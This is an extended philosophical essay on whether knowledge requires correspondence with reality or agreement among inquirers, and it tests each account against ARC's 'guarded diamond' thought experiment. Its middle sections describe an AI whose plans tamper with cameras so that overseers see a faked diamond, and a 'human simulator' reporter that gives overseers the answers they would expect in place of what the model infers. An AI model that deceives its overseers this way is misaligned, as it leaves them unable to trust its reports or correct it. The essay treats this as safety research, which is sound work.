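# Does knowing require matching reality or agreement among inquirers?

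## What the question asks, and an example to test the answers

A central problem in epistemology, the study of knowledge, is what separates knowing something from merely believing it. Philosophers give several kinds of answer. On a correspondence account, a belief is knowledge only if it matches how things are, independently of what anyone thinks, and is suitably connected to the fact. On an ideal-consensus account, truth, and so knowledge, is what inquirers would agree on if they carried inquiry far enough. On an actual-community account, knowledge is a status that a real community grants to a claim or a person by its own standards. Other philosophers think the standard for knowing varies. Contextualists think it depends on the context of whoever uses the word "knows", and holders of an interest-relative account think that whether someone knows something depends partly on what is at stake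 for that person.

The disagreement now applies to AI systems as well as people. Researchers train them to forecast events, and a system may forecast well by relying on facts that nobody around it has noticed. Whether such a system knows things its users do not, and what exactly it would know, depends on which account of knowledge is right.

### Truth, and what it takes to know it

Asking whether knowledge requires matching reality or agreement among inquirers mixes two questions, what makes a claim true and what else a true belief needs to count as knowledge. *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry last revised in January 2026, has a simple example that separates them. If a tossed coin came up heads but nobody ever looks at it, it is true that it came up heads, although no one can find out. On this view, truth depends on how things are, and whether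 a person has access to the truth is a separate question.

Since the questions are separate, a philosopher can combine different answers to them. Someone can think that truth is correspondence and still be a contextualist about "knows", because contextualism is about the standard a belief has to meet, not the nature of truth. An ideal-consensus account, by contrast, starts with a view of truth, and its view of knowledge follows from that.

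Most epistemologists agree that nobody can know a falsehood. Eighty-four is not a prime number, so nobody knows that it is, however sure they feel. Philosophers call a verb factive if it implies the truth of what follows it. "Knows" is the standard example, while "believes" is not factive. Allan Hazlett argues that the verb "knows" is not factive either, because people also use it for things that turn out to be false. For example, spectators may say they "knew" the home team would lose when it was far behind late in a match, even though it went on to win. Most epistemologists hear such remarks as exaggeration. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Analysis of Knowledge*, even Hazlett accepts that knowledge itself, the state that epistemologists study, requires truth.

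In a weak sense of "belief", a fan who thinks the home team will probably win believes that it will. Epistemologists usually mean something stronger, closer to having settled the question. They use "credence" for the probability that a person or system assigns to a claim. A fan with a credence of 0.7 in a win need not believe outright that the team will win. Similarly, if a machine outputs only probabilities, it is not obvious that a high one amounts to a belief.

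A few philosophers doubt that knowledge requires belief. Colin Radford described a man, Albert, who takes a history quiz convinced that he is guessing and gets most of the answers right, including the year of Queen Elizabeth's death. Radford held that Albert knows the year because he once learned it, although he does not believe his own answer. Critics reply either that Albert tacitly believes his answer or that he does not know it.

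True belief still seems too little for knowledge. Suppose William flips a coin, feels certain for no reason that it will land tails, and turns out to be right. He made a lucky guess. He lacks what epistemologists call justification, which is evidence that properly supports the belief. People can have justification without ever having argued for a belief. Most people know that five plus five equals ten, though they have never tried to justify it. Epistemologists disagree about where the support has to come from. Internalists consider only the believer's own mental states, while externalists allow outside factors to count, such as whether the process that produced the belief tends to produce true ones. Some philosophers also accept a weaker sense of "know" that requires only true belief. For example, a teacher who asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria may just want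 to count the right answers.

Put together, the three conditions give the justified-true-belief analysis. A person S knows that P if and only if

1. P is true,
2. S believes that P, and
3. S is justified in believing that P.

People often call this the traditional definition of knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes that as a convenient fiction, because the people who spelled the definition out were mainly its twentieth-century critics. The most influential of them, Gettier, assumed in his three-page paper *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) that a person can be justified in believing something false, and that someone who correctly deduces a second belief from a justified one is justified in the second as well.

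In his first example, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact, Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, though he does not realise it. His belief is true, and by the two assumptions it is justified. But it is not knowledge, because the coins in his own pocket make it true, and he based it on a count of the coins in Jones's.

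Nearly all epistemologists now accept that cases like this refute the definition. Such cases are much older than Gettier's paper. The Indian philosopher Dharmottara, writing around 770, described a thirsty traveller who takes a mirage for water and then finds real water under a rock at that spot. Philosophers have made many attempts since 1963 to repair or replace the definition, but none has won wide acceptance.

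### The guarded diamond

A thought experiment from AI safety illustrates these distinctions. It comes from the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, whose sensors and machinery are meant to protect a diamond from thieves. The machinery is too complicated for people to operate well, so an AI system operates it.

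The central part of this system is a predictor, a model trained to forecast observations. It takes in what the camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera would record if the vault carried out those actions. The overseers, who train, question and rely on the predictor, watch predicted videos and judge how good the outcomes look. Another model learns to imitate their judgements, and the system searches for plans that score well.

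The overseers cannot follow most of the plans and see only the video. A plan that keeps the diamond safe can produce the same video as one that leaves a fake on the pedestal. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues are unwilling to depend on them, partly because a clever enough plan might defeat every sensor, and partly because having to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI seems a bad position to be in.

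It is natural to say that the predictor "knows" about the tampering, because it still forecasts the camera's output correctly after the camera has stopped showing what is in the room. A model with no information about the tampering could hardly do that. Christiano and colleagues rely a good deal on this argument, though they admit they have no formal definition of knowledge and offer only informal criteria for using the word.

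Gettier's pattern is easy to reproduce in the vault. Suppose thieves set the camera to replay an old recording, then lose their nerve and leave without the diamond. The overseers watch the recording and believe, on what looks like good evidence, that the diamond is on its pedestal. Their belief is true, but the video would have looked the same if the thieves had taken the diamond.

Christiano and colleagues consider an obvious remedy, which is to attach a reporter to the predictor. The reporter would use the predictor's internal states to answer the overseers' questions in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. The overseers would train it on easy scenarios, in which a weak AI runs the vault and they can be confident about what happened. They would then hope that it keeps answering honestly in scenarios they cannot follow.

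But two quite different reporters would do equally well in training. One, the direct translator, translates what the predictor has inferred into human terms. The other, the human simulator, answers with what a human would believe after seeing the same observations.

To show how the two differ inside, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the overseers both reason with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams whose nodes stand for variables and whose arrows show which variables depend on which. Fixing the values of some nodes gives probabilities for the others. The overseers' network might have one node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The predictor's might instead have a node for every position in space, recording what is there. A direct translator searches the positions for the diamond and sets the overseers' node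 accordingly. A human simulator does not use the positions. It applies the overseers' own style of inference to the video and the action sequence alone, and reports the result.

If the overseers label every training example correctly, the direct translator and the human simulator give identical answers in training and score equally well. If the overseers make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces them. Their answers differ only when a plan fools the overseers. The direct translator then answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is on the pedestal. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, described the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

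### Three test cases

Three versions of the story show where the accounts of knowledge disagree. In all three, the diamond is gone but the video shows it in place. The credences are illustrative and are also the same in each version. The predictor has a credence of 0.98 that the diamond is gone, and the overseers have a credence of 0.98 that it is still there. The overseers are as confident as the predictor, so if the predictor knows something they don't, that can't be because it is more confident.

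In the *swapped-diamond case*, someone has replaced the diamond with a convincing fake. The overseers have seen only a video, but they have every concept they need and know how to settle the matter by inspecting the stone. Christiano and colleagues regard a plain removal and replacement as a very clear case, in which a model that answered "the diamond is still there" would almost certainly have the information to answer better.

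In the *unknown-physics case*, the tampering uses a fact about transistors that human science has not found. Christiano and colleagues imagine such an attack, which corrupts computer memory under conditions that look harmless to people. Overseers who patiently checked a hundred software weaknesses that human engineers could think of would catch much ordinary tampering but still miss this. To keep the case distinct from the swapped diamond, suppose also that nobody can enter the vault, and that the same effect falsifies the reading of every instrument the overseers could point at the pedestal. The overseers understand the sentence "the diamond is gone" as well as anyone does, but they have no present way of finding out that it is true. Christiano and colleagues take such cases seriously because they think that training a model may reach some facts more easily than scientists can.

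In the *no-counterpart case*, the predictor's concepts match no human ones. This is an extreme form of ontology mismatch, a difference between the basic concepts in which the predictor and the overseers describe the world. In a milder form, one party might describe a room in terms of solid objects and the other in terms of atoms, and a patient translator could get from one description to the other. Christiano and colleagues allow that, in the worst case, the network that predicts best might have no nodes for familiar things such as diamonds and robbers. They worry most about a messy mismatch, in which the predictor may not even use anything that a human would recognise as an abstraction. They also give a more everyday example of mismatched concepts, in which an AI models flu as caused by viruses while its overseers attribute it to miasma, the bad air that people once blamed for disease.

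Christiano and colleagues tentatively suggest how an AI should answer when its overseers ask whether there was miasma at a party. If ten guests fall ill, and miasma is the only explanation the overseers have for that kind of cluster, the AI should say yes, because something real produces the clusters they use the word to explain. If a poisoner got hold of the guest list, the AI should say no, even though the overseers might blame miasma again. Christiano and colleagues don't put much weight on either answer, because they think the human theory of miasma is too thin to yield unambiguous statements. They limit their project to questions that already mean something to the overseers and that have a clear answer for anyone who understood what was going on. That limit is reasonable for a machine learning project, but a theory of knowledge still has to deal with the cases outside it.

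The credences are also harder to interpret in the vault version of this case. If the predictor has no concept of a diamond, its 0.98 is a credence in some condition expressed in its own terms. Someone who had mastered both the predictor's vocabulary and ours might translate that condition as "the diamond is gone". But people could dispute whether that translation is correct, and therefore whether the predictor has any credence about the diamond at all.

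### A disagreement in the comments

Readers of the Alignment Research Center's work soon encountered the philosophical question. In *ELK Thought Dump* ("ELK" is short for "eliciting latent knowledge"), an essay relating the diamond problem to ideas from philosophy, Demski (2022) remarked that the problem depends on the notion of knowledge but comes with no precise definition of it. The contrast between matching reality, eventual agreement and shifting standards came up in the comments on the essay.

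One commenter argued that people use the word "knowledge" differently in different contexts, and that this is fine. In mathematics, people know the theorems that follow from their axioms, but they also say they know that P is not equal to NP, an unproved conjecture in computer science. Knowledge about the world can be a correspondence between beliefs and reality. People even apply the word to falsehoods, as in the commenter's example, "I knew he was dead, until he showed up on my doorstep." The commenter offered this as a case for pragmatism but doubted that it directly helped with the diamond. If anything, it made the problem harder, because someone would have to work out which kind of knowledge the human was asking for.

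A second commenter objected to the label. They admitted to not having read deeply on pragmatism about knowledge, but described it as roughly the view that knowledge is whatever the scientific community eventually agrees on. A pragmatist of that kind would rule out, on principle, any example in which the predictor's knowledge goes beyond human science. The unknown-physics case looks like such an example, although that depends largely on how far "eventually" extends. The first commenter replied that the pragmatist they had in mind was closer to Richard Rorty, who looked to the standards of actual communities, than to Charles Sanders Peirce, who tied truth to what inquiry would conclude in the end.

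The second commenter said that the first commenter's position is usually called contextualism, and fully accepted it as a description of how people talk. But they thought the diamond problem raised the different question of which notion of knowledge matters for reducing the risks from AI. They did not think the answer was obvious, and did not offer one.

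## Knowledge as a belief that matches reality

The oldest answer to the commenters' question, and probably the one most people would give first, is that the predictor knows the diamond is gone because it is, and because the predictor's state depends on that fact in the right way. Philosophers have mostly discussed truth and this kind of dependence in separate literatures.

### Truth as correspondence

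Aristotle held that speaking truly means saying "of what is that it is", and of what is not that it is not. His definition barely mentions a relation between words and the world, but later writers made that relation central. Thomas Aquinas called truth the equation of thing and intellect, and Philoponus, an ancient commentator on Aristotle, compared it to the fit of a shoe, which belongs to neither the shoe nor the foot alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Correspondence Theory of Truth*, early modern philosophers generally thought the view too obvious to need much discussion.

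Falsehood was harder to explain. If judging truly is judging what is, then judging falsely seems to be judging what is not, which sounds like judging nothing. Plato solved this by treating a sentence as a structure. "Theaetetus sits" names a person and ascribes a state to him, and it is false if he is in some other state. The person and the state of sitting are both real enough, even when the sentence is false.

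Bertrand Russell and G. E. Moore gave the theory its standard modern form early in the twentieth century. In Russell's version, a belief is true when a fact corresponds to it and false when none does. Other philosophers talk instead about states of affairs, some of which obtain and some of which don't. On their version, the overseers' false belief in the swapped-diamond case corresponds to a state of affairs that doesn't obtain, the diamond's being on the pedestal. This makes it easier to say what a false belief is about, but it counts states of affairs that don't obtain as part of reality.

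In the 1930s the logician Alfred Tarski made the idea precise for formal languages. He required a definition of truth for a language to imply every sentence of the pattern

"p" is true if and only if p,

for example, "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. The pattern isn't itself a definition, because the letter p is only a placeholder. Tarski built his definition from the parts of sentences. Names refer to objects, and objects satisfy predicates, as snow satisfies "x is white". A simple sentence is true if the object its name refers to satisfies its predicate. Further rules cover complex cases. An object satisfies "x is not F" if it does not satisfy "x is F", and "p or q" is true if at least one of its halves is. With a short list of names and predicates and a few such rules, Tarski could define truth for infinitely many sentences without mentioning facts.

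Tarski's definition of truth does not explain why a name refers to one object and not another. Hartry Field complained in 1972 that Tarski had in effect just listed names with their bearers, and that such a list explains reference no better than a table of the elements' valences explains valence. Field hoped a causal theory of reference would fill the gap, while Donald Davidson thought reference needed no such explanation. Philosophers still dispute whether Tarski's definition counts as a correspondence theory.

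Correspondence is the most popular view of truth among philosophers. In a 2009 survey of 99 leading departments, 50.8 per cent of respondents accepted or leaned towards it. Another 24.8 per cent favoured deflationary theories, on which there is little more to truth than Tarski's pattern. Only 6.9 per cent favoured epistemic theories, which define truth in terms of something like justification or agreement.

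### From a true belief to knowledge

A match is not enough for knowledge, as William's lucky guess about the coin shows. Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, looked to the causes of a belief for what else is needed. He used the example of Humperdink to argue against an older proposal that a belief is justified if holding it guarantees that it is true. Humperdink has learned from an untrustworthy logic teacher that any "or" statement with at least forty parts is very probably true. He uses this rule to accept a statement whose seventh part happens to be "I exist". He can't be wrong, since he has to exist to believe anything, but he isn't justified, because a bad rule led him to the belief.

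Goldman's own theory, process reliabilism, holds roughly that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, such as good eyesight in daylight but not wishful thinking. In the simplest version for knowledge, given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism*, S knows that p if and only if p is true, S believes that p, and a reliable process formed the belief. Goldman left it open whether people with justified beliefs can defend them, or even know that they are justified. So someone could know something without being able to explain how they know it.

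Robert Nozick looked instead at how a belief would have varied with the fact. Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, an abridgement from his 1981 book *Philosophical Explanations*, gave four conditions for S to know that p:

1. p is true.
2. S believes that p.
3. S would not believe that p if p were false.
4. S would believe that p if p were true.

Philosophers call condition 3 sensitivity and condition 4 adherence. A belief that meets both tracks the truth. Sensitivity requires that S would not believe p in the situations most like ours in which p is false. Adherence requires more than that p is true and S believes it. S must also be such that they would still believe p if circumstances had been slightly different and p had still been true.

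Sensitivity handles a famous example well. Henry drives past a barn and believes that it is one, unaware that the region is full of papier-mâché fakes. If the object had not been a barn, it might well have been a fake, and Henry would still have believed it was a barn, so he does not know that it is one. If the fakes were all in another country, he might well know, even though his state of mind would be the same.

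Nozick also needed adherence to handle the case of a man floating in a tank while psychologists stimulate his brain. They happen to give him the belief that he is in a tank. The belief is sensitive, since he would not have it if he weren't in the tank. But it does not adhere to the truth, because the psychologists could just as easily have given him the opposite belief while he was in the tank. Nozick concluded that the man did not know he was in a tank.

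Nozick then had to amend both conditions because of the case of a grandmother who can see that her grandson is well. If the boy had been ill, the family would have kept him away and told her he was fine, so she would still have believed that he was well. Yet she surely knows that he is well. Nozick's solution was to hold the method of forming the belief fixed. If she used the same method, looking at him, she would believe that he was well if he were well, and would not if he were ill.

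It is hard to say what her method was, though. In *Where Tracking Loses Traction*, Barrington lists candidates such as eyesight, looking at her grandson, and looking at things about twenty feet away. If the method is as specific as "watching him zip around", he has to be zipping around in every situation we consider, including those in which he is ill. She would believe he was well even in those situations, so her belief would not be sensitive. Process reliabilists have a similar difficulty, the generality problem, because any actual process belongs to many types, some more reliable than others. *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief*, a later paper in the tracking tradition, applies the test to a believer's reasons instead. On this account, a true belief is knowledge if the believer holds it for reasons that would not have obtained if it were false.

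Sensitivity also seems to rule out some very secure beliefs. Barrington is certain that Socrates was not thinking about the new PlayStation when he took the hemlock. Even the nearest situations where Socrates was thinking about it are absurdly remote, but in them Barrington would still believe that he wasn't. So the belief is not sensitive, and by Nozick's test Barrington does not know it.

Partly because of cases like this, many epistemologists prefer a condition called safety, which Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard have defended in different versions. A belief is safe if it is true in nearly all nearby situations where the person forms it in the same way. Sensitivity depends on situations in which the claim is false, however far away, while safety depends only on nearby situations in which the person believes the claim. Barrington's belief about Socrates is safe, but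 Henry's belief among the facsimiles is not, because he could easily have looked at one of them. Safety also allows an ordinary person to know that they are not a brain in a tank, which Nozick's test never does.

Neither condition requires a person to have good reason to trust their method. Barrington imagines a patient who chooses a medical test that a mass of evidence has discredited. By an extraordinary coincidence, the evidence is misleading and the test is very accurate, so the patient's belief in the result tracks the truth. Barrington thinks the patient does not know the result is right, but admits that an externalist like Nozick may not share that reaction. The disagreement also matters for the predictor, which could be extremely reliable without having anything like a reason to trust itself.

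### Williamson's alternative

The accounts so far treat knowledge as true belief plus something else. Williamson thinks this approach is mistaken. In *Where Did It Come From?* (2022), he recalls that even as a student he found the search for definitions depressing. Each proposed analysis met a counterexample and gained a new clause, but the definitions did not seem to get any closer to the truth. He takes knowing to be a mental state in its own right, one that implies truth and belief but can't be constructed from belief and other ingredients more basic than knowledge. Similarly, being red implies being coloured, but the only thing you can add to "coloured" to get "red" is redness itself.

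Reactions to the idea vary widely. When Williamson gave a talk on it in New Mexico in 1994, one philosopher exclaimed that they would give up philosophy if they thought he was right. A professor of English in the audience couldn't see why such an easy question needed a paper.

One of Williamson's arguments is that telling things apart depends on knowledge. To discriminate two rods by length is to come to know that they differ in length. If they are equally long, nobody can discriminate them, although someone may have the illusion of doing so. Rational belief is different, because a person can rationally but wrongly believe that two equal rods differ. One could add the requirement that the rational belief be true, but Williamson regards that sort of patch as a sign that the approach is flawed. Since discrimination is so basic to thinking, he takes its dependence on knowledge as some evidence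 that knowledge is basic too.

The argument shows that at least one basic ability is factive. It is less clear that it shows knowledge to be unanalysable, since a successful analysis would also imply that nobody can know a falsehood. If Williamson is right, knowing still requires the world to be as the knower takes it to be, but we have no complete list of requirements. We could test whether a machine met several requirements for knowing something, but meeting them all would not settle whether it knew.

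### Neptune and Vulcan

The best reason to accept the correspondence account is that a whole community can be wrong even when it has reasoned well.

By the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from its calculated path. In Paris, Urbain Le Verrier worked out where an unseen planet would have to be to pull Uranus off course, and sent the position to the Berlin Observatory. On the night of 23 September 1846, Johann Galle, an astronomer there, found Neptune within about a degree of the predicted position.

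In 1859 Le Verrier reported another irregularity. Mercury's point of closest approach to the Sun was shifting about 38 seconds of arc per century faster than Newton's theory allowed. He suggested that a planet, or a group of smaller bodies, lay inside Mercury's orbit. A country doctor named Edmond Lescarbault said he had seen a dark spot cross the Sun that spring. Le Verrier questioned him and was convinced, and the planet was soon named Vulcan. Many astronomers accepted it, and two American observers reported seeing it during the eclipse of 1878. But astronomers could not observe it reliably, and in 1915 Albert Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for Mercury's motion without it.

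In 1860 the beliefs in Neptune and Vulcan had a lot in common. Le Verrier had inferred both planets in the same way from the same theory of gravity, and someone had reported seeing each one. The observations of Neptune were much better, but many competent people believed in both planets. On the correspondence account, Le Verrier knew in 1860 that Neptune existed but did not know that Vulcan did, because there was no Vulcan. This was true even though astronomers would not have a better explanation of Mercury's orbit for another half century.

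The account also explains why astronomers searched for Vulcan during eclipses. They wanted to find out whether the planet was there, and they could be wrong about that. If being true were just being accepted, they would have had little reason to look for a planet whose existence was already widely accepted. Williamson makes a related point about geometry. People were once certain that space is Euclidean, and they were wrong. Their error shows that people can mistake ignorance for knowledge, but not that they never know anything.

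The pair does not refute every rival to correspondence, however. Astronomers eventually stopped believing in Vulcan, so someone who defines truth as what inquirers would agree on in the end can reach the same verdict. To distinguish that view from correspondence, we need a truth that inquiry would never reach, perhaps the result of a coin toss that nobody looked at.

Whether Le Verrier knew about Neptune in the summer of 1846, before anyone had recognised it through a telescope, may depend on which kind of reliability knowledge requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* distinguishes local reliability, which concerns situations close to the particular case, from global reliability, which concerns a method's record across its uses. His belief looks locally reliable, because without Neptune, Uranus would presumably have kept closer to its calculated path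 and he would not have inferred a planet. Globally, the method of inferring unseen planets from irregular orbits went on to produce one success and one failure in his own hands. A tracking theorist could therefore credit him with knowledge that summer while a process reliabilist hesitated. He did not know Neptune's distance from the Sun, which he put at about 36 times the Earth's when it is about 30 times.

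### Objections and replies

Perhaps the most influential objection to correspondence is that nobody can compare a belief directly with the world, because we have access to things only through perception and thought. According to this objection, if truth is a match with things as they are in themselves, we could never establish that any belief was true, and knowledge would be impossible.

What makes a claim true is different from how people test it. Galle tested Le Verrier's belief by describing the stars he could see while his assistant, Heinrich d'Arrest, checked them against a new star chart, and one of them was not on it. This was a good way to find out whether there was a planet, but the claim was true because the planet was there all along. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example. People knew that the Nile contained water long before anyone knew that water is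 H2O. In the same way, truth can be correspondence with reality even if nobody tests a claim by checking for that correspondence.

The objection also relies on the idea that knowing something requires knowing that one's belief is true. The usual definitions of knowledge don't require this, and the idea may come from confusing knowing with knowing that one knows. It also isn't clear that rival theories do better, since checking whether a belief coheres with all of one's other beliefs seems at least as hard as checking whether a planet exists. This reply only partly answers the objection, because a person may lack knowledge and have no way to discover that they lack it. Defenders of correspondence generally accept this possibility.

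Another objection is that "matching" is obscure. A belief about a planet does not resemble a planet. Some correspondence theorists answer that the resemblance is structural, with the parts of a sentence standing for parts of a fact. That works well for "the cat is on the mat", but it seems to require strange facts for sentences containing "not" and "or". Hornsby (1997), in *Truth*, revives a more general argument from Gottlob Frege. If a thought corresponded perfectly to something, it would be that thing. If it only has to correspond in some respect, then to learn whether it is true we must ask whether it is true that it corresponds in that respect, and so on without end. Hornsby concludes that true thoughts are facts, rather than things that correspond to facts, where a "thought" is what someone thinks and not the act of thinking it.

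The regress is less damaging than it looks. It would count against any definition of truth, as Frege saw. It also assumes that we have to settle whether a belief about the planet corresponds to reality before we can settle the question about the planet itself. The comparison objection made much the same assumption.

Truth-maker theorists respond to the obscurity with a weaker requirement. They hold that something in the world makes each truth true, but they don't require a separate matching fact for every sentence. Neptune's existence makes it true that Neptune exists, and also that Neptune or Vulcan exists. Negative truths are a problem for this view because it is hard to find anything in the world that makes it true that Vulcan does not exist, or that the diamond is not on the pedestal. David Armstrong proposed a "totality fact", the fact that the positive facts are all the facts there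 are, but this isn't obviously less strange than the negative facts Russell accepted.

Deflationists would drop the talk of matching. They hold that "Vulcan exists" is true if and only if Vulcan exists, and that there is nothing more to explain. Correspondence theorists object that the pattern "'p' is true if and only if p" cannot be turned into a general statement about what all truths have in common. This is a real problem for a theory of truth but a small one for a theory of knowledge, because the condition for "Vulcan exists" to be true still does not mention what astronomers believe, and most deflationists agree that the world is largely independent of what we think. Deflationists can also keep Nozick's conditions, since a condition like "If there were no planet there, Le Verrier would not believe that there was" does not use the word "true". So someone who finds "correspondence" obscure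 can give up the word and keep most of the account.

Mathematics and ethics raise a different problem, because they seem to contain truths but nothing for those truths to match. A correspondence theorist who agrees that there are no moral facts might say that moral claims are neither true nor false, or that they are all false. Others reduce moral facts to facts about social behaviour, or insist that there are moral facts. Pluralists such as Crispin Wright and Michael Lynch hold that truth is correspondence in some subjects and something else, such as coherence, in others. They then have to explain mixed claims such as "immoral acts happen in space and time", where it is not clear which kind of truth applies.

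Mathematics also poses a problem for the link between belief and fact. We can't easily ask what someone would believe if a theorem were false, because it could not have been false. For the same reason, a belief in a theorem is automatically safe, even if the person reached it by confused reasoning. Philosophers usually respond by asking whether the same method could easily have led to other, false beliefs. These problems don't make correspondence less plausible for planets or diamonds, which it suits best.

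### What the predictor knows

On the correspondence account, the predictor knows that p and its overseers do not if

1. p is true, whatever anyone thinks,
2. the predictor believes that p, or has an internal state that does the work of a belief,
3. that state depends on the fact in the right way, and
4. the overseers either do not believe that p or lack such a link themselves.

Reliabilists, tracking theorists and defenders of safety would define "the right way" differently. Williamson could accept the first three conditions as requirements for the predictor's knowledge, but not as a definition of it. Christiano and colleagues similarly look for a feature of the predictor's computation that robustly correlates with the fact and improves the predictor's predictions because of that correlation. A real machine may not have such a feature, but the verdicts below depend on the assumptions that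 this one does and that its credence of 0.98 amounts to belief.

In the swapped-diamond case, the predictor and the overseers may both know what the video shows, but only the predictor knows that the diamond is gone. Even with a credence of 0.98 that the diamond is still there, the overseers do not know that it is, because it isn't.

The verdict on the unknown-physics case is the same. The overseers cannot check whether the diamond is gone, and human science cannot yet explain the tampering, but knowledge on this view requires neither. The predictor would know even if no human ever found out. The overseers might then have no way to tell that it knew, even though they have to rely on it.

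The correspondence account only partly settles the no-counterpart case. The predictor's state is linked to some fact about the vault that the overseers have no beliefs about in those terms, so the predictor knows something they do not. Whether it knows that the diamond is gone depends on what its state is about. Some philosophers think the content of a belief consists of the objects and properties it concerns. They could allow that the predictor shares the overseers' content if its terms picked out the same stone and the same place, as "water" and "H2O" pick out the same stuff. Others follow Frege and think contents consist of concepts. They would deny that the predictor knows that the diamond is gone, since it has no concept of a diamond, although they could agree that the same fact makes both its belief and the human sentence true. The correspondence account needs a theory of reference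 to choose between these answers, and Hilary Putnam argued that no match with the world could settle what a state refers to.

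## Knowledge as what inquirers would agree on if inquiry went on long enough

On the correspondence account, the diamond could be gone even if no investigation, however long, would reveal it. Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher and scientist who founded pragmatism, wanted an account of truth that would mean something to people trying to find things out. He did not deny that true beliefs correspond to reality, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019), he thought this was correct only in name and useless for explaining why true beliefs are valuable or how to look for them. His alternative became the model for the ideal-consensus account.

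### Four ways of settling an opinion

In *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), Peirce described doubt as an uneasy state that people struggle to escape, and belief as a calm one that gives them settled habits of action. He called the struggle inquiry and held that its only aim is to settle opinion. He argued that even people who imagine they want a true opinion, and not just a firm one, are satisfied by a firm belief whether or not it is true, because they think each of their beliefs is true.

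If inquiry aims only to settle belief, any method that produces firm beliefs might seem good enough. Peirce compared four such methods. In the method of tenacity, people hold on to what they already believe and avoid anything that could change it. For example, a friend once begged Peirce not to read a certain newspaper in case it altered his opinion on free trade. Peirce thought tenacity fails because people influence each other, so a tenacious person will sooner or later come to think that other people's opinions are as good as their own.

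With the method of authority, a state or church teaches one doctrine and punishes dissent. This can keep opinion steady for centuries, but no institution can regulate every belief, and a few people always notice that people in other countries and ages have believed something different. With the *a priori* method, people talk freely and adopt whatever seems agreeable to reason. Plato found it reasonable that the distances between the heavenly spheres should match the lengths of strings that sound in harmony, and Peirce pointed out that someone else might prefer Kepler's theory, in which the spheres fit around regular solids. Peirce thought this method made inquiry a matter of taste, which follows fashion.

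Only the method of science makes belief depend on something that our thinking does not affect. It rests on the assumptions that there are real things, that they act on our senses in regular ways, and that anyone with enough experience who reasons about it enough will reach the same conclusion. Peirce admitted that he could not use the method to prove these assumptions. He replied that people come to doubt the other methods by practising them, but do not come to doubt science this way. He also thought that anyone troubled by two conflicting claims already assumes that the claims are about something.

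The scientific method is also the only one of the four that a person can apply wrongly. A scientist can follow rules that later investigation would show to be mistaken, but a state that relies on authority cannot misapply its method, because the only test is what the state thinks. Since authority can produce agreement too, Peirce cannot have equated truth with just any agreement, only with agreement that comes from the right kind of inquiry.

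### The opinion that inquiry would reach

In a second paper published two months later, *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), Peirce proposed a rule for finding out what a concept means. We should ask what effects we think the thing has, counting only those that might make a practical difference. Our idea of those effects is our whole idea of the thing. To call something hard, for example, is to expect that many other substances will not scratch it.

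Peirce then applied the rule to reality. He first defined the real as whatever has its characteristics "independent of what anybody may think them to be", which a correspondence theorist could accept. But he did not think this definition made the idea fully clear, so he asked what effects real things have. They cause beliefs, so he next asked how true beliefs differ from false ones. He answered that investigators who start from different places end up with the same true beliefs. For example, one person may measure the speed of light from the transits of Venus, another from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, and others by the methods of Fizeau and Foucault. Their first results may differ, but they converge as each method improves. Peirce generalised from such cases and defined truth as the opinion that everyone who investigates is "fated" to agree on in the end, and the real as what that opinion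 represents.

This seems to contradict his first definition, because it makes reality depend on what people will eventually think. Peirce raised this objection himself. He answered that reality is independent of what you, I or any finite number of people think, though not of thought in general. The real is whatever the final opinion represents, but what anyone actually thinks does not determine what that opinion is. He allowed that everyone might accept an arbitrary proposition for as long as the human race lasted, but held that this would not make it true. If another species with the ability and inclination to investigate arose after us, it would eventually reach the true opinion.

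Peirce used "fated" to mean only that something is sure to happen. He later relied less on fate and more on conditionals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his 1908 remark that truth, if it consists in satisfaction, must be the satisfaction people would find if they pushed inquiry to its end. A claim can be true on that wording even if nobody ever finishes investigating it.

How far the community of inquirers extends matters a good deal for the predictor. Peirce discussed this in the third paper of the series, in connection with probability. He imagined a man who must draw one card from either a pack of 25 red cards and one black or a pack of 25 black cards and one red. A red card brings eternal happiness and a black one eternal misery. Obviously he should choose the mostly red pack. But Peirce thought probabilities describe what happens over a long run of cases, and this man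 draws only once. Even a lifetime contains a finite number of risks. Peirce concluded that reasoning from probabilities makes sense only for people who identify their interests with those of an unlimited community, including every race of beings with whom we can have an "immediate or mediate intellectual relation". He thought we could hope that such a community will last, but could have no reason to believe it will last forever.

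That passage is about whose interests a reasoner must share, not whose agreement makes a claim true. Still, it fits Peirce's remark about a species that might succeed us, since he did not limit the community to humans in either place.

### Putnam, Habermas and Misak

Hilary Putnam revived the idea a century later. As Sankey recounts in *Putnam's Internal Realism in Retrospect*, Putnam held what he called internal realism from the mid-1970s until around 1990. He had come to doubt that words could refer by matching a world independent of all our descriptions. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), he suggested that truth is an idealisation of rational acceptability, so that a statement is true if it would be justified under ideal conditions for judging it. He compared such conditions to frictionless planes, which nobody can build but engineers can approximate. He denied that truth is simply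 what it is rational to accept, since it was probably rational three thousand years ago to accept that the earth is flat, but the earth was not flat then.

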